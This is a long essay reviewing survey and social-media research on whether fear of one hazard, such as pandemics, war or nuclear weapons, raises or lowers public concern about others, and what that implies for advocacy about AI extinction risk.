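Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not detectably change. Answers to the fourth, about its seriousness "for you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that people were causing it. All of these changes were tiny, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. In the second survey, 55% of respondents still considered climate change a bigger threat to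 the world's future than COVID-19, while 33% considered COVID-19 the bigger threat. They were evenly split on which was the bigger threat to the UK.

Evensen and colleagues also collected nearly 124 million tweets sent from the UK, which showed that attention to the climate did fall. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of them in the year to February 2020 and in 0.064% over the next six months. The share was higher in every month of the earlier period than in any month of the later one. Tweets about COVID-19 were too few to have caused this drop by diluting the rest, since the word "covid" appeared in only about 1.5% of tweets after February.

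This is evidence against a finite pool of worry, with two reservations. First, the 14 months between the surveys also included youth climate strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires, which could have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues thought it unlikely that such distant events could offset the effect of a pandemic that touched people's own lives. Second, the survey measured belief that climate change is real and serious, so it mostly shows that people still acknowledged the danger. They could have acknowledged it just as firmly while feeling less anxious about it.

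Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, asked about worry directly and about attention separately. They found that as attention to and worry about COVID-19 increased, attention to climate change decreased but worry about it did not. According to an early account of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), they gathered about 15,000 survey responses between December 2019 and August 2020 in six cities in the United States, Italy and China, along with 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. They also surveyed a representative sample of about 5,000 Americans in April 2020.

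The supplement to the preprint of *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* lists the coefficients for the six cities. Each coefficient is the change in people's answers when the logarithm of daily COVID-19 cases rose by one.

| Threat | Worry | How much people discussed it | How much they thought about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
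| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.004 | −0.01 |
| Terrorism | +0.001 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The figures for climate change and terrorism are very small. If the logarithms are natural ones, a thousandfold rise in cases went with a rise of about 0.07 points in worry about climate change and an equal fall in how much people thought about it. Both changes are statistically distinguishable from zero, since each estimate is based on more than 15,000 responses, but they are too small to notice in an individual. Worry about terrorism did not change. The 2020 account nevertheless concludes that "worry begets worry". The 2023 article is more cautious, saying only that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

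By contrast, people worried, thought and talked more about the economy as cases rose. Newspapers and Twitter showed the same split, with more about the economy and unemployment and less about climate change and terrorism. The obvious explanation is that the pandemic was closing shops and putting people out of work. Attention therefore seems to move towards threats that people connect with the crisis and away from others.

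The effect on worry about AI would then depend largely on the kind of nuclear crisis. If an automated warning system caused a false alarm, the news would probably cover AI heavily. After a border clash between two nuclear-armed states, AI would more likely get little coverage, as terrorism did in 2020.

In the American survey, people who scored one point higher on worry about COVID-19 scored 0.49 points higher on worry about climate change, after adjustment for party, ideology and other characteristics. This could mean that worry about one hazard spreads to others, but the same pattern would also appear if some people worry more about risks in general.

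A general disposition to worry cannot fully explain the link, however, because people who worry about everything should also have worried about the economy and immigration. The link was only 0.17 for the economy, 0.07 for immigration and almost zero for illegal immigration. The global spread of worry that Johnson and Tversky found would not produce this pattern either. One plausible reason for the pattern is that American politics had tied COVID-19 and climate change together, so the same people heard from the same sources that both were serious. Adjusting for party and ideology would remove only part of this effect. Sisco and colleagues also found that people saw some similarity between the two threats, but this did not fully explain the link.

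People who had worse personal experiences of COVID-19 also tended to worry more about climate change, though this link was much weaker, at 0.13. Experience is a somewhat better test than worry, because an anxious temperament does not cause infection. Still, the people with the worst experiences in April 2020 differed from everyone else in many other ways.

Other results are mixed. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, a study of Twitter from 2019 to 2021, links more COVID-19 cases and deaths with fewer tweets about climate change. The climate tweets people did send also expressed less fear and anger. This is probably the best evidence from the pandemic for a finite pool of worry, although people may have been expressing their anger about lockdowns instead. In surveys, one team found a small fall in climate concern in Norway, while another found a rise across several European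 countries. Together, these findings suggest that the pandemic's effect on climate worry was close to zero and that its direction depended on the place and the questions asked.

The 2008 financial crisis seems to have reduced concern about climate change more than the pandemic did. Whitmarsh found that the perceived severity of climate change fell sharply in Britain between 2003 and 2008, and she attributed this to the looming crisis. The difference may be that people who fear for their jobs have a motive to doubt a problem whose solution might raise their bills, while people who fear a virus do not.

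### A predator and prey model of worry

Spread and competition could also both be at work between the same two worries, with one raising the second while the second lowers the first. Rabbits and foxes are related this way, since more rabbits mean more foxes but more foxes mean fewer rabbits. Marasco and colleagues asked whether worries might be too, using data from 31 countries between 2012 and 2019 in the Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion poll. In each survey, interviewers asked roughly 1,000 people per country to name up to two of the most important issues they personally faced. Marasco and colleagues sorted the answers into environment, safety, economy, immigration and social issues, with another category for "other", "none" and "don't know".

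They assumed that each category *i* has a pull on people, *f*ᵢ, which changes over time, and that its share of the answers is

*P*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(*f*ₕ))

where the sum runs over the five worries and the 1 stands for the residual category. Let *g*ᵢ be the rate at which *f*ᵢ is changing. Differentiating the share gives

d*P*ᵢ/d*t* = *P*ᵢ × [*g*ᵢ(1 − *P*ᵢ) − Σ *g*ₕ*P*ₕ]

where the sum now covers only the other four worries. Ecologists use equations of this form, named after Lotka and Volterra, for species that compete or eat one another. The first term in the brackets is the worry's own growth. The second is what it loses to the others, or gains from them if their *g* is negative.

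Suppose the environment has 10% of the answers and the economy 50%, and only the economy's pull is changing. If *g* for the economy is 0.2 a year, the environment loses one percentage point a year (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01). If *g* is −0.2, the environment gains one point a year. Marasco and colleagues would count the first case as evidence for a finite pool of worry and the second as evidence for affect generalisation.

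Concern about the economy reportedly lowered concern about the environment 60.6% of the time, while concern about the environment raised concern about the economy 61.7% of the time. About 36% of all interactions were of this predator-prey type, in which one worry lowers a second and the second raises the first. The proposed pyramid of worries puts the economy at the base and the environment, which other worries lower most often, at the top.

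The labels are hard to accept, though, because the second case above is classed as fear spreading from one subject to the other. In that case, worry about the economy is fading and worry about the environment is taking up some of its share, which is what we would expect if people had a finite pool of worry.

When both worries are changing, the published rule's result depends only on the worry supposedly being affected. If the environment's own *g* is positive, every other worry is counted as reducing it. The figure of 60.6% is therefore the same whether the other worry is the economy or all the other worries together, because it is the share of the time in which the environment was gaining ground on the residual category. Likewise, 61.7% is the share of the time in which the economy was losing ground, which is unsurprising in a period when Europe was recovering from its debt crisis. Two independent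 trends could produce both numbers even if neither worry affected the other.

The poll also let people name only two issues, so choosing one left less room for others, as with the causes of extinction in Elsey and Moss's survey. The closest category to nuclear war was "defence/foreign affairs", and AI was not listed. The study therefore does little to settle whether worry about one hazard raises or lowers worry about others. The idea of a lopsided relationship is still useful. Fear of nuclear war could make people more worried about AI, because an AI might start one, while fear of AI could make them think less about nuclear weapons.

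### War and worry about the climate

War is closer to this subject than a pandemic is. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in government-held Ukraine in September and October 2023. Interviewers asked how much the war had changed people's lives, on a scale from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years. Just over half said their lives had changed completely (10).

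The people the war had affected most, who answered 10, were also the most worried about the weather. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people's capacity for worry were strictly limited. Of those who answered 10, 55.5% were rather or very worried about the weather, compared with 43.7% of those who answered 5 or less. After adjusting for age, sex, region and type of settlement, the odds of high rather than low worry were 2.35 times as great for the most affected group as for the least affected. People who answered 6 to 9 did not differ clearly from those who answered 5 or less.

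Błaszczyk and Dyczek think that only the most severe experiences make people sensitive to other threats. Perhaps losing a home or a power supply shows someone how fragile everything else is. That would encourage an advocate, since the same lesson applies to AI. But a single survey cannot rule out other explanations. People who tend to give extreme answers will say both "10" and "very worried". Anxious people may feel the war more and also fear storms more. And someone whose roof is damaged has good reason to worry about the weather, even if worry about one threat does not spread to others. Błaszczyk and Dyczek had no answers from before the invasion for comparison. They also chose not to adjust for displacement or economic status, because these might be consequences of the war.

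The regional figures also cast doubt on the idea that exposure to war increases other worries. People in the east, where much of the fighting was, were less likely to report high worry about the weather than people in the west, centre or south, though there may be cultural reasons for this. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

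Błaszczyk and Dyczek also describe two experiments on Europeans outside the war. In one, mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced support for climate policies, compared with a message about the climate alone. In the other, the war did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action.

The first result resembles that of Bostrom and colleagues, whose American respondents backed fewer climate policies after answering questions about the coronavirus. Support for climate research was 39% lower in the pandemic survey than in the climate survey, while support for pandemic research was only 16% lower in the climate survey than in the pandemic survey. The gap was smaller for the pandemic, the more urgent threat, and AI would be the less urgent threat during a nuclear crisis.

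Lower support for a policy need not mean less worry, however. Bostrom and colleagues suggested that some people may accept that public money is limited. A person equally afraid of two things can still want the government to deal with the nearer one first. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls this "rational prioritization" and lists it with the finite pool of worry as a reason concern about air pollution might have fallen during the pandemic. Both explanations would look the same to an advocate who wants a law passed, but worry that someone has set aside may come back once the crisis is over.

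### Why attention can fall while worry does not

Part of the answer is that researchers measure attention and worry differently. A woman who spends an hour reading about the virus cannot spend that hour reading about the climate, and a count of her tweets will show it. Her worry is measured only when an interviewer asks about it. The question makes her think about climate change, and she reports what she has believed for years, like the woman with cancer in the Institute of Medicine's comparison. Surveys could therefore miss a real fall in how much people worry from day to day.

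Familiarity probably matters too. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in Britain, since attitudes tend to settle as people get to know a subject. Concern about nuclear war has had eighty years to settle, but concern about AI has had far less time, and few people in Elsey and Moss's British survey named it. Worry about AI may therefore not last through a nuclear crisis as well as worry about the climate lasted through the pandemic. Molecular nanotechnology is less familiar still, and many people don't worry about it to begin with.

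Losing public attention may limit concern about a new hazard more than concern about a familiar one, even if nobody becomes less worried. People who already believed in climate change in 2020 did not need reminding of the argument. Most people have not heard the argument that AI could escape human control, and an article cannot persuade them of it if they read the news about missiles instead.

### The missing experiment

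No published experiment appears to have raised fear of nuclear war in randomly chosen people and then measured their concern about AI or nanotechnology. One may exist, since research on how worries affect one another is scattered across several fields, but the studies described here do not cite one. Researchers have randomly assigned people to read about extinction from AI and then asked them about AI's present harms, but both worries are about AI.

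Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. The pandemic changed beliefs about climate change in Britain by at most about 0.09 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group, or 3,800 in all. That is not much more than the 3,203 people Bostrom and colleagues recruited in six days. If the effect on AI were as large as the mood effects in Johnson and Tversky's experiments seemed to be, a few hundred people would probably be enough.

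Historical events have not provided the missing evidence either. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 revived fears of nuclear war, and in principle pollsters could have checked whether concern about AI rose or fell as those fears grew. But ChatGPT came out nine months later, so comparing opinions about AI from 2021 with those from 2023 would mostly measure the effect of its release.

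## Judging AI by comparison with nuclear weapons

Someone who is alarmed about AI because they have compared it with nuclear weapons has a reason for their alarm, not just a bad mood. For an advocate, this seems the most promising way that concern could spread from one hazard to the other, because a reason can outlast a week of frightening news. But people can also object to a reason, and AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons in several ways.

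There is fairly good evidence that people judge new hazards by familiar ones, but it is much less clear that they think of nuclear weapons when they hear about AI. In some polls, most respondents have agreed with a sentence that mentions extinction from AI and nuclear war together, but those polls cannot show whether mentioning nuclear war affected the answers.

### How people use a hazard they know

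In *How does the general public evaluate risk information?* (2007), Visschers, Meertens and colleagues studied what people do when they first read about a danger. They wrote realistic newspaper articles about six little-known hazards, such as acrylamide, a substance in some foods that may cause cancer in large amounts. They then interviewed 11 people individually and 28 in groups, mostly in Maastricht, the Netherlands. Participants often compared the new hazard with one they knew, usually without prompting.

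The choice of comparison could change the conclusion. One woman thought of chips, which she already considered unhealthy because of the fat, and decided that acrylamide was bad for her too. Another thought of fruit sprayed with insecticide and concluded that nobody could avoid acrylamide and that she would accept it.

Participants used comparisons for four purposes. Some wanted to convey how bad the harm could be, like the person who thought of thalidomide when reading about chemicals in cosmetics. Others pointed out that people already put up with similar risks, that risky things have benefits, or that earlier problems had been solved, as when manufacturers replaced the CFCs in refrigerators. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons could serve any of these purposes. An advocate who mentions the bomb cannot be sure whether people will think of Hiroshima, of eighty years without a nuclear war, of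 nuclear electricity, or of arms control treaties.

In a second study, 256 Dutch adults rated three hazards that were unfamiliar at the time: food irradiation, bird flu and trains carrying chlorine. They also named a hazard that each one reminded them of, and rated it a week later. The correlations between the two ratings ranged from 0.40 to 0.48. A general tendency to rate hazards as more or less risky could produce such correlations, so Visschers and colleagues also had people rate unrelated hazards, such as a future flood. For bird flu and chlorine, but not for food irradiation, the ratings matched those of the associated hazard more closely than those of the unrelated one. The general tendency alone does not explain the link in those two cases. Visschers and colleagues left it to others to test whether thinking of the familiar hazard changed anyone's view of the new one.

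In the study, people chose comparisons based on the kind of thing a hazard's name suggested. How dangerous the hazards seemed did not explain the choice, and neither did features such as whether a person could control them. Food irradiation, for example, reminded people of genetically modified food because both involve food, and of mobile phones because both involve radiation.

People may not connect AI with nuclear weapons unaided, because the two have dissimilar names. "Artificial intelligence" suggests computers and robots, so people may think first of lost jobs, stolen data or films. A person can also fear extinction from AI without ever having compared it with nuclear war, since fiction about machines that exterminate humanity is older than the bomb. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, for example, manufactured workers rebel and wipe out the human race.

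An advocate can suggest the comparison herself. In the Dutch survey, people's ratings of the new hazards matched comparisons that others had thought of about as well as they matched their own, with a possible exception for chlorine. Still, Visschers and colleagues advised communicators to test comparisons before using them, since people reject some. They thought it might be even more important to explain how the familiar hazard differs from the new one, so that people don't carry over the wrong features.

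### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists usually describe which hazards feel alike using two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. In a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies on nine scales, and these two dimensions summarised most of the differences. A hazard is high on dread if people think of it as catastrophic and fatal and feel a gut-level fear of it. Later studies added lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits to dread. A hazard is high on unfamiliarity (the researchers wrote "unknown risk") if it is new, its harm is delayed, and neither scientists nor the people exposed to it understand it well.

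Nuclear technology is the classic example of a dreaded risk. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on dread in the larger set of hazards that Slovic (1987) mapped. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study in 2013 with 83 Americans recruited online. The ranking of the 30 risks had hardly changed, and dread influenced people's judgments more than in the original. They rated nuclear power second riskiest, after handguns, although a separate group of respondents had rated its benefits above average.

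Neither AI nor nuclear weapons were among those 30 items. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) reports ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI, on the same nine characteristics, but it analyses the pattern across all the risks and not AI in particular. Data collection ended in October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. With so many risks, the characteristics divided less neatly into two dimensions. One dimension, mainly dread, was dominant and had a correlation of 0.82 with how risky people thought something was. Newness and being unknown were related to this dimension at least as strongly as to the second one. If that holds for AI, people might dread it less as they get used to it, but the ratings come from a single period and cannot show such a change.

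The most direct comparison comes from a survey of Americans' reactions to 100 risks, which Friedman reported in *Priorities for Preventive Action*. It also predates ChatGPT. Here is where nuclear war and AI ranked, with 1 as the highest:

| Rank among 100 risks | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | 7 | 90 |
| Disaster potential | 5 | 97 |
| Priority | 21 | 88 |
| Harm | 96 | 95 |
| Perceived mortality | 98 | 96 |

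Respondents ranked AI and nuclear war next to each other, near the bottom, on harm and mortality. Presumably they were thinking of current harm, and neither was killing many Americans. They worried far more about nuclear war because they could imagine it as a disaster, and evidently could not imagine AI as one or did not try. They rated very few risks, among them extraterrestrials and hernias, as having less disaster potential than AI.

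The comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because nuclear war is an event and AI is a technology. Readers know what goes wrong in a "nuclear war", but they may picture a smart speaker when they read "artificial intelligence". A phrase such as "AI takes over the world" would be a better match, and people do respond differently to descriptions of AI disasters. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and about 120 AI experts to rate 18 scenarios. Both groups thought existential scenarios, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging. That is roughly how people see nuclear war, which *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* describes as highly dreaded but fairly improbable in most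 people's eyes.

In Friedman's survey, the label "AI" did not resemble nuclear war, but in the later survey, AI's worst outcomes did. An advocate who wants to draw the comparison probably has to describe those outcomes first.

Friedman's rankings also suggest how much she could gain. If the comparison worked perfectly and Americans came to treat AI exactly as they treated nuclear war, AI would rise from 88th to about 21st in priority, just behind prescription drug overdoses. That is a big improvement, but not the exceptional concern advocates have in mind. Friedman noted that campaigns to raise awareness of AI and other dangers assume voters would give these dangers greater priority if they understood the possible damage. Most people already think nuclear war would do enormous damage, and they still rank it behind air pollution and diabetes.

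### The argument from nuclear weapons

Written out, the argument that an advocate would like her audience to accept goes like this:

1. Nuclear weapons can destroy civilisation.
2. That danger justifies exceptional precautions.
3. AI resembles nuclear weapons in the relevant respects.
4. So AI justifies exceptional precautions too.

Few people would dispute the claim about nuclear weapons, so the disagreement is mostly over whether AI resembles them. Which similarities matter depends on how much the argument is meant to establish. If the conclusion is only that AI deserves some kind of exceptional precaution, the one similarity that matters is that AI could also destroy civilisation. A sceptic can accept the claim about nuclear weapons and still deny this. To change her mind, the advocate needs a separate argument that AI is dangerous, such as the control argument that Vold and Harris describe,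 and the comparison then adds very little.

The comparison with nuclear weapons removes one objection to worrying about AI, the vague sense many people have that talk of a technology ending civilisation is science fiction. Engineers have already built something that could kill billions of people, and sensible governments put a great deal of effort into preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. Someone who accepts this can still doubt the case for AI risk, but not merely because it sounds too strange.

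The conclusion that AI needs the *same* precautions as nuclear weapons, such as treaties, inspections and limits on who may own it, requires a much closer resemblance between the two. AI would have to be dangerous in a similar way and controllable by similar means.

Most people have seen a photograph of a mushroom cloud. AI has no equivalent image, which may be one reason so few British respondents named it. The lack of an image makes the comparison with nuclear weapons less persuasive, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, just as the lack of photographs of a mushroom cloud over a city in 1944 didn't show whether nuclear weapons would be.

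Companies sell AI to hospitals, schools and offices, while a nuclear warhead has no use apart from deterrence. The same kind of AI system that worries advocates may also help doctors. This difference matters because people tend to think useful technologies are safer. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 survey in which Americans generally expected more benefit than harm from AI and worried more about concrete problems like job losses than about existential risk. Nuclear weapons don't threaten to replace workers, so this large part of public concern about AI has no nuclear counterpart.

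Nuclear power is a closer match, since it supplies electricity and comes from the same science as the bomb. People can see a technology's benefits and still dread it, as they have with nuclear power, which should encourage an advocate a little. But she may not want AI to be treated like nuclear power. Many people who favour nuclear power think dread led governments to over-regulate it, and they could easily draw the same lesson for AI.

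Nine states have nuclear weapons, but competing private companies build most of the leading AI systems, so a treaty between governments on AI would also have to bind firms. The public does not seem to want the companies in charge. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked who should manage risks from advanced AI, more than half of voters and more than half of experts chose an option that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. Only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. The question did not mention nuclear weapons, so people can favour something like the nuclear model of governance without being prompted to make the comparison.

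**Ease of copying.** Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large plants, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy at almost no cost. Training the largest models requires huge data centres, which inspectors could find, so a treaty limiting training would resemble nuclear arms control much more than one limiting possession. Easy copying strengthens the case for taking precautions against dangerous AI systems, but it also makes the precautions used for nuclear weapons less likely to work.

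A nuclear war starts only if somebody decides to launch a weapon, even if a faulty warning system has misled them. Deterrence relies on this because it works by making leaders afraid of retaliation. According to the control argument, an AI system could cause a catastrophe that no person had chosen, and the threat of retaliation might not deter it. The nuclear comparison could therefore badly mislead people who think of AI as a kind of bomb, since they may conclude that it is safe as long as the right country has it.

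Other dangers from AI fit the comparison better. Terrorists who use AI to make weapons, or governments that rush an untested system into service, are making familiar kinds of decisions. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, voters rated misuse as more damaging, relative to other risks, than the experts did. Voters who thought misuse likely also tended to think geopolitical threats likely, and those who thought geopolitical threats likely tended to think catastrophes likely. Since these voters already think about AI and war together, the comparison with nuclear weapons would probably make sense to them, though it might also lead them to think the danger lies entirely in who controls the AI.

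In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote with two colleagues that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee efforts to build superintelligence. Their proposal relied on the idea that data centres can be inspected much as nuclear facilities are, and this part of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is fairly strong.

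The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the critics. They argue that AI is a "normal technology", closer to electricity or the internet than to a weapon, and expect it to spread gradually, giving people time to adapt. They think attempts to stop powerful AI from proliferating would be hard to enforce and would concentrate it in a few hands, leaving society more fragile. Someone could accept this objection to non-proliferation without accepting their view of the size of the danger. AI is easy to copy, which does make non-proliferation look difficult. But studying nuclear weapons won't settle whether AI will spread as gradually as electricity did.

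### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The best-known example of the comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

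The signatories claimed only that AI belongs on the same list of priorities as nuclear war, not that it works like a nuclear weapon or needs the same kind of treaty. Most of the differences above therefore don't count against the statement. This is probably one reason so many people signed it, and it may also explain why pollsters have easily found agreement with the same wording.

| Who answered | When | Number | Agreed |
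|---|---|---|---|
| US voters | July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates | April 2024 | 273 | about 40% |
| Audience at a Harvard book talk, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 93% |
| The same people, after the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 96% |

The polling company YouGov conducted the voter survey for the AI Policy Institute. The student figure comes from *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). That survey included a neutral option, so 40% agreement does not mean that the other 60% disagreed.

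These figures are not a trend, even though agreement seems to fall and then rise steeply, because each poll reached a different kind of person. The last survey polled people who attended a March evening talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they are not typical of the general public. Kestin and Soares (2026), who ran that survey and report it in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, acknowledge that their audience selected itself. They also suggest that the high agreement is consistent with concern having grown as AI advanced, but it would be equally consistent with no change in the general public.

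Someone can also agree with the statement without thinking much about extinction. Hirabayashi and colleagues invited the students to write down their biggest concerns about generative AI. Nine wrote about extinction, and 44 wrote about job losses. As in the British polls, far more people accepted the danger when asked about it than raised it themselves.

Agreeing with the statement also doesn't mean that voters think extinction is likely. Before the Harvard talk, 43% of the audience put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power below 40%, yet only 7% did not agree with the statement. This is reasonable, because a person who puts the chance at 5% could still want the risk to be a global priority, just as she might insure her house against fire. The 70% of voters who agreed could therefore include many who think the danger is remote. Voters could also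 agree that AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war without deciding which of the three should get less money.

The Harvard event provides some evidence about persuasion. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%, but the answers came in broad bands, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

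Agreement with the statement had little room to rise. It went from 93% to 96%, a difference of about two people, although the share who agreed *strongly* rose from 73% to 85%. The study had no comparison group, and the two men who ran it were also the speaker and the moderator. Kestin and Soares recognise that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Even so, the results suggest that an hour of discussion about AI itself can change newcomers' views. The words about nuclear war were the same in both surveys, so they cannot account for the change.

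### Why the polls cannot test the comparison

All the respondents in the table read the same sentence, so we can't tell whether the mention of nuclear war persuaded any of them. With no other risk mentioned, perhaps 70% of voters would have agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, or perhaps only 50%. Agreement could even have been higher without the comparison. Visschers and colleagues saw people use comparisons for contrast as well as likeness, so someone who sees AI listed next to nuclear war may think AI is trivial by comparison.

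The sentence also mentions pandemics, and in July 2023 most voters had recently lived through one. If the list made AI seem more serious, the reason might be COVID-19 rather than nuclear war. Other voters might have responded to the word "extinction", or agreed simply because preventing it is hard to oppose.

The student survey weakly suggests that something other than nuclear concern influenced the answers. Students who had taken a computer science course on AI were more likely to agree with the statement than those who had not. Presumably the course taught them more about AI and nothing about nuclear weapons. But students who were already worried about AI may have been keener to take it.

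A proper test would randomly assign people to one of four versions of the sentence, which would mention no other risk, only pandemics, only nuclear war, or both. If about 70% of people agreed with the original wording, detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two versions would take roughly 1,400 people per version, or about 5,500 altogether, which is large for a poll but not unusual.

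Even then, a higher figure for the nuclear version would show only that mentioning nuclear war helped. It might help by making the sentence sound important, which would work equally well on someone who never thinks about nuclear war. If concern carries over, the mention should make more difference to people who fear nuclear war than to people who do not. The pollster would have to ask about that fear beforehand, preferably some days earlier so that the question did not bring nuclear war to mind. She would also need about four times as many people in each version to detect a five-point gap between the two groups. If she found no such gap, advocates could still use the sentence, but they would have no reason to take it to peace groups first.

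## Whether living with nuclear weapons makes people tolerate other risks

A voter who agrees that AI is in the same category of risk as nuclear war may want the government to treat it as an emergency, or she may think people can live with AI as they have lived with nuclear weapons. If many people hold the second view, eighty years with nuclear weapons have made it harder for advocates to win support for urgent action on AI.

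Living with nuclear weapons could have made people more tolerant of other risks in three ways. They may have grown numb to the prospect of mass death, they may treat the nuclear risk as a precedent for accepting others, or they may have concluded from their own survival that such warnings are exaggerated. There is reasonable evidence that most people live with nuclear weapons without doing much about them, but almost none that this makes them more willing to accept dangers from AI or nanotechnology.

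### What people put up with and what they would choose

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer which risks society finds acceptable from what it already does, an approach called revealed preferences. For activities such as driving, flying and using electricity, he estimated the risk of death from accident records and the benefit in dollars, then looked for a relationship between the two. He had to assume that the records were good enough and that past preferences would last. He reported that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk seemed to rise roughly with the cube of the benefit.

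Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and could not recover these rules. The best fit for voluntary risks was a power of 1.8 instead of 3. For involuntary risks it was about the sixth power, but that curve was fitted to only three points, because Starr had assigned no benefit to the fourth, natural hazards. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio such as 1,000 could describe the gap between them. Starr's inputs were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, while another reasonable method gave at most about $100.

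The method would fail for nuclear weapons even with perfect data. It counts past deaths, and no one has died in a nuclear attack since 1945, so the accident record would make the weapons look almost harmless. A small chance of a billion deaths doesn't appear in the statistics unless those deaths occur. Otway and Cohen pointed out that such records also don't show how people perceived a risk at the time.

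A worse problem with treating the arsenals as something the public chose is that nobody can opt out of a nuclear war. Governments built the first bombs in secret and have rarely asked voters about them since. In polls from the early 1980s, 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, according to the Institute of Medicine review, and they did not get one. But most of them opposed a freeze by the United States alone, so many did tolerate American weapons as long as the Soviet Union had its own.

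The alternative, called expressed preferences, is to ask people what risks they would accept. Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues did this in the same 1978 study that measured dread. Participants saw little systematic relationship between the risks and benefits of the 30 activities and technologies, and they generally considered the current risks too high. But when they said what level of risk would be acceptable, they allowed more risk for more benefit.

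The participants were 76 members of a civic organisation, who may have been unusually ready to demand improvements. Still, their answers give reason not to assume that people approve of whatever risks they live with. They also suggest that people's tolerance of AI will depend mainly on what they think it does for them, and perhaps little on their experience of living with nuclear weapons.

### Numbness, or nothing to be done

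The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and found that many had stopped feeling almost at once. One man assigned to cremate the dead had handled the bodies like freight, and was horrified years later by how businesslike he had been. Lifton called this psychic numbing, and came to believe that it also affected people who had never seen a bomb fall. In *Beyond psychic numbing* (1982), he examined the psychological effects of stockpiling nuclear weapons and found some hope in the public awareness that was then strengthening the movement against them. In a later interview, *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he said that people recognise the possibility of a nuclear holocaust in some corner of their minds but numb themselves to it considerably, so he did not think they were simply in denial.

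Reading about missiles in the newspaper is very different from being surrounded by corpses, but surveys of Americans in the 1980s do show something that looks like numbness. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Together, these answers imply roughly a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet most people seldom worried about it and did nothing about it.

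Numbness is only one explanation for the gap between what people believe about nuclear war and what they do about it. Fiske thought the gap was "not at all surprising", because most people do little about any political issue. The activists differed from everyone else mainly in thinking about nuclear war more often and in believing that citizens could help prevent it. Someone who thinks a letter would change nothing acts consistently by not writing one, whether or not she is afraid. The Institute of Medicine review also warned that alarmed researchers may assume that everyone else is suppressing the same alarm.

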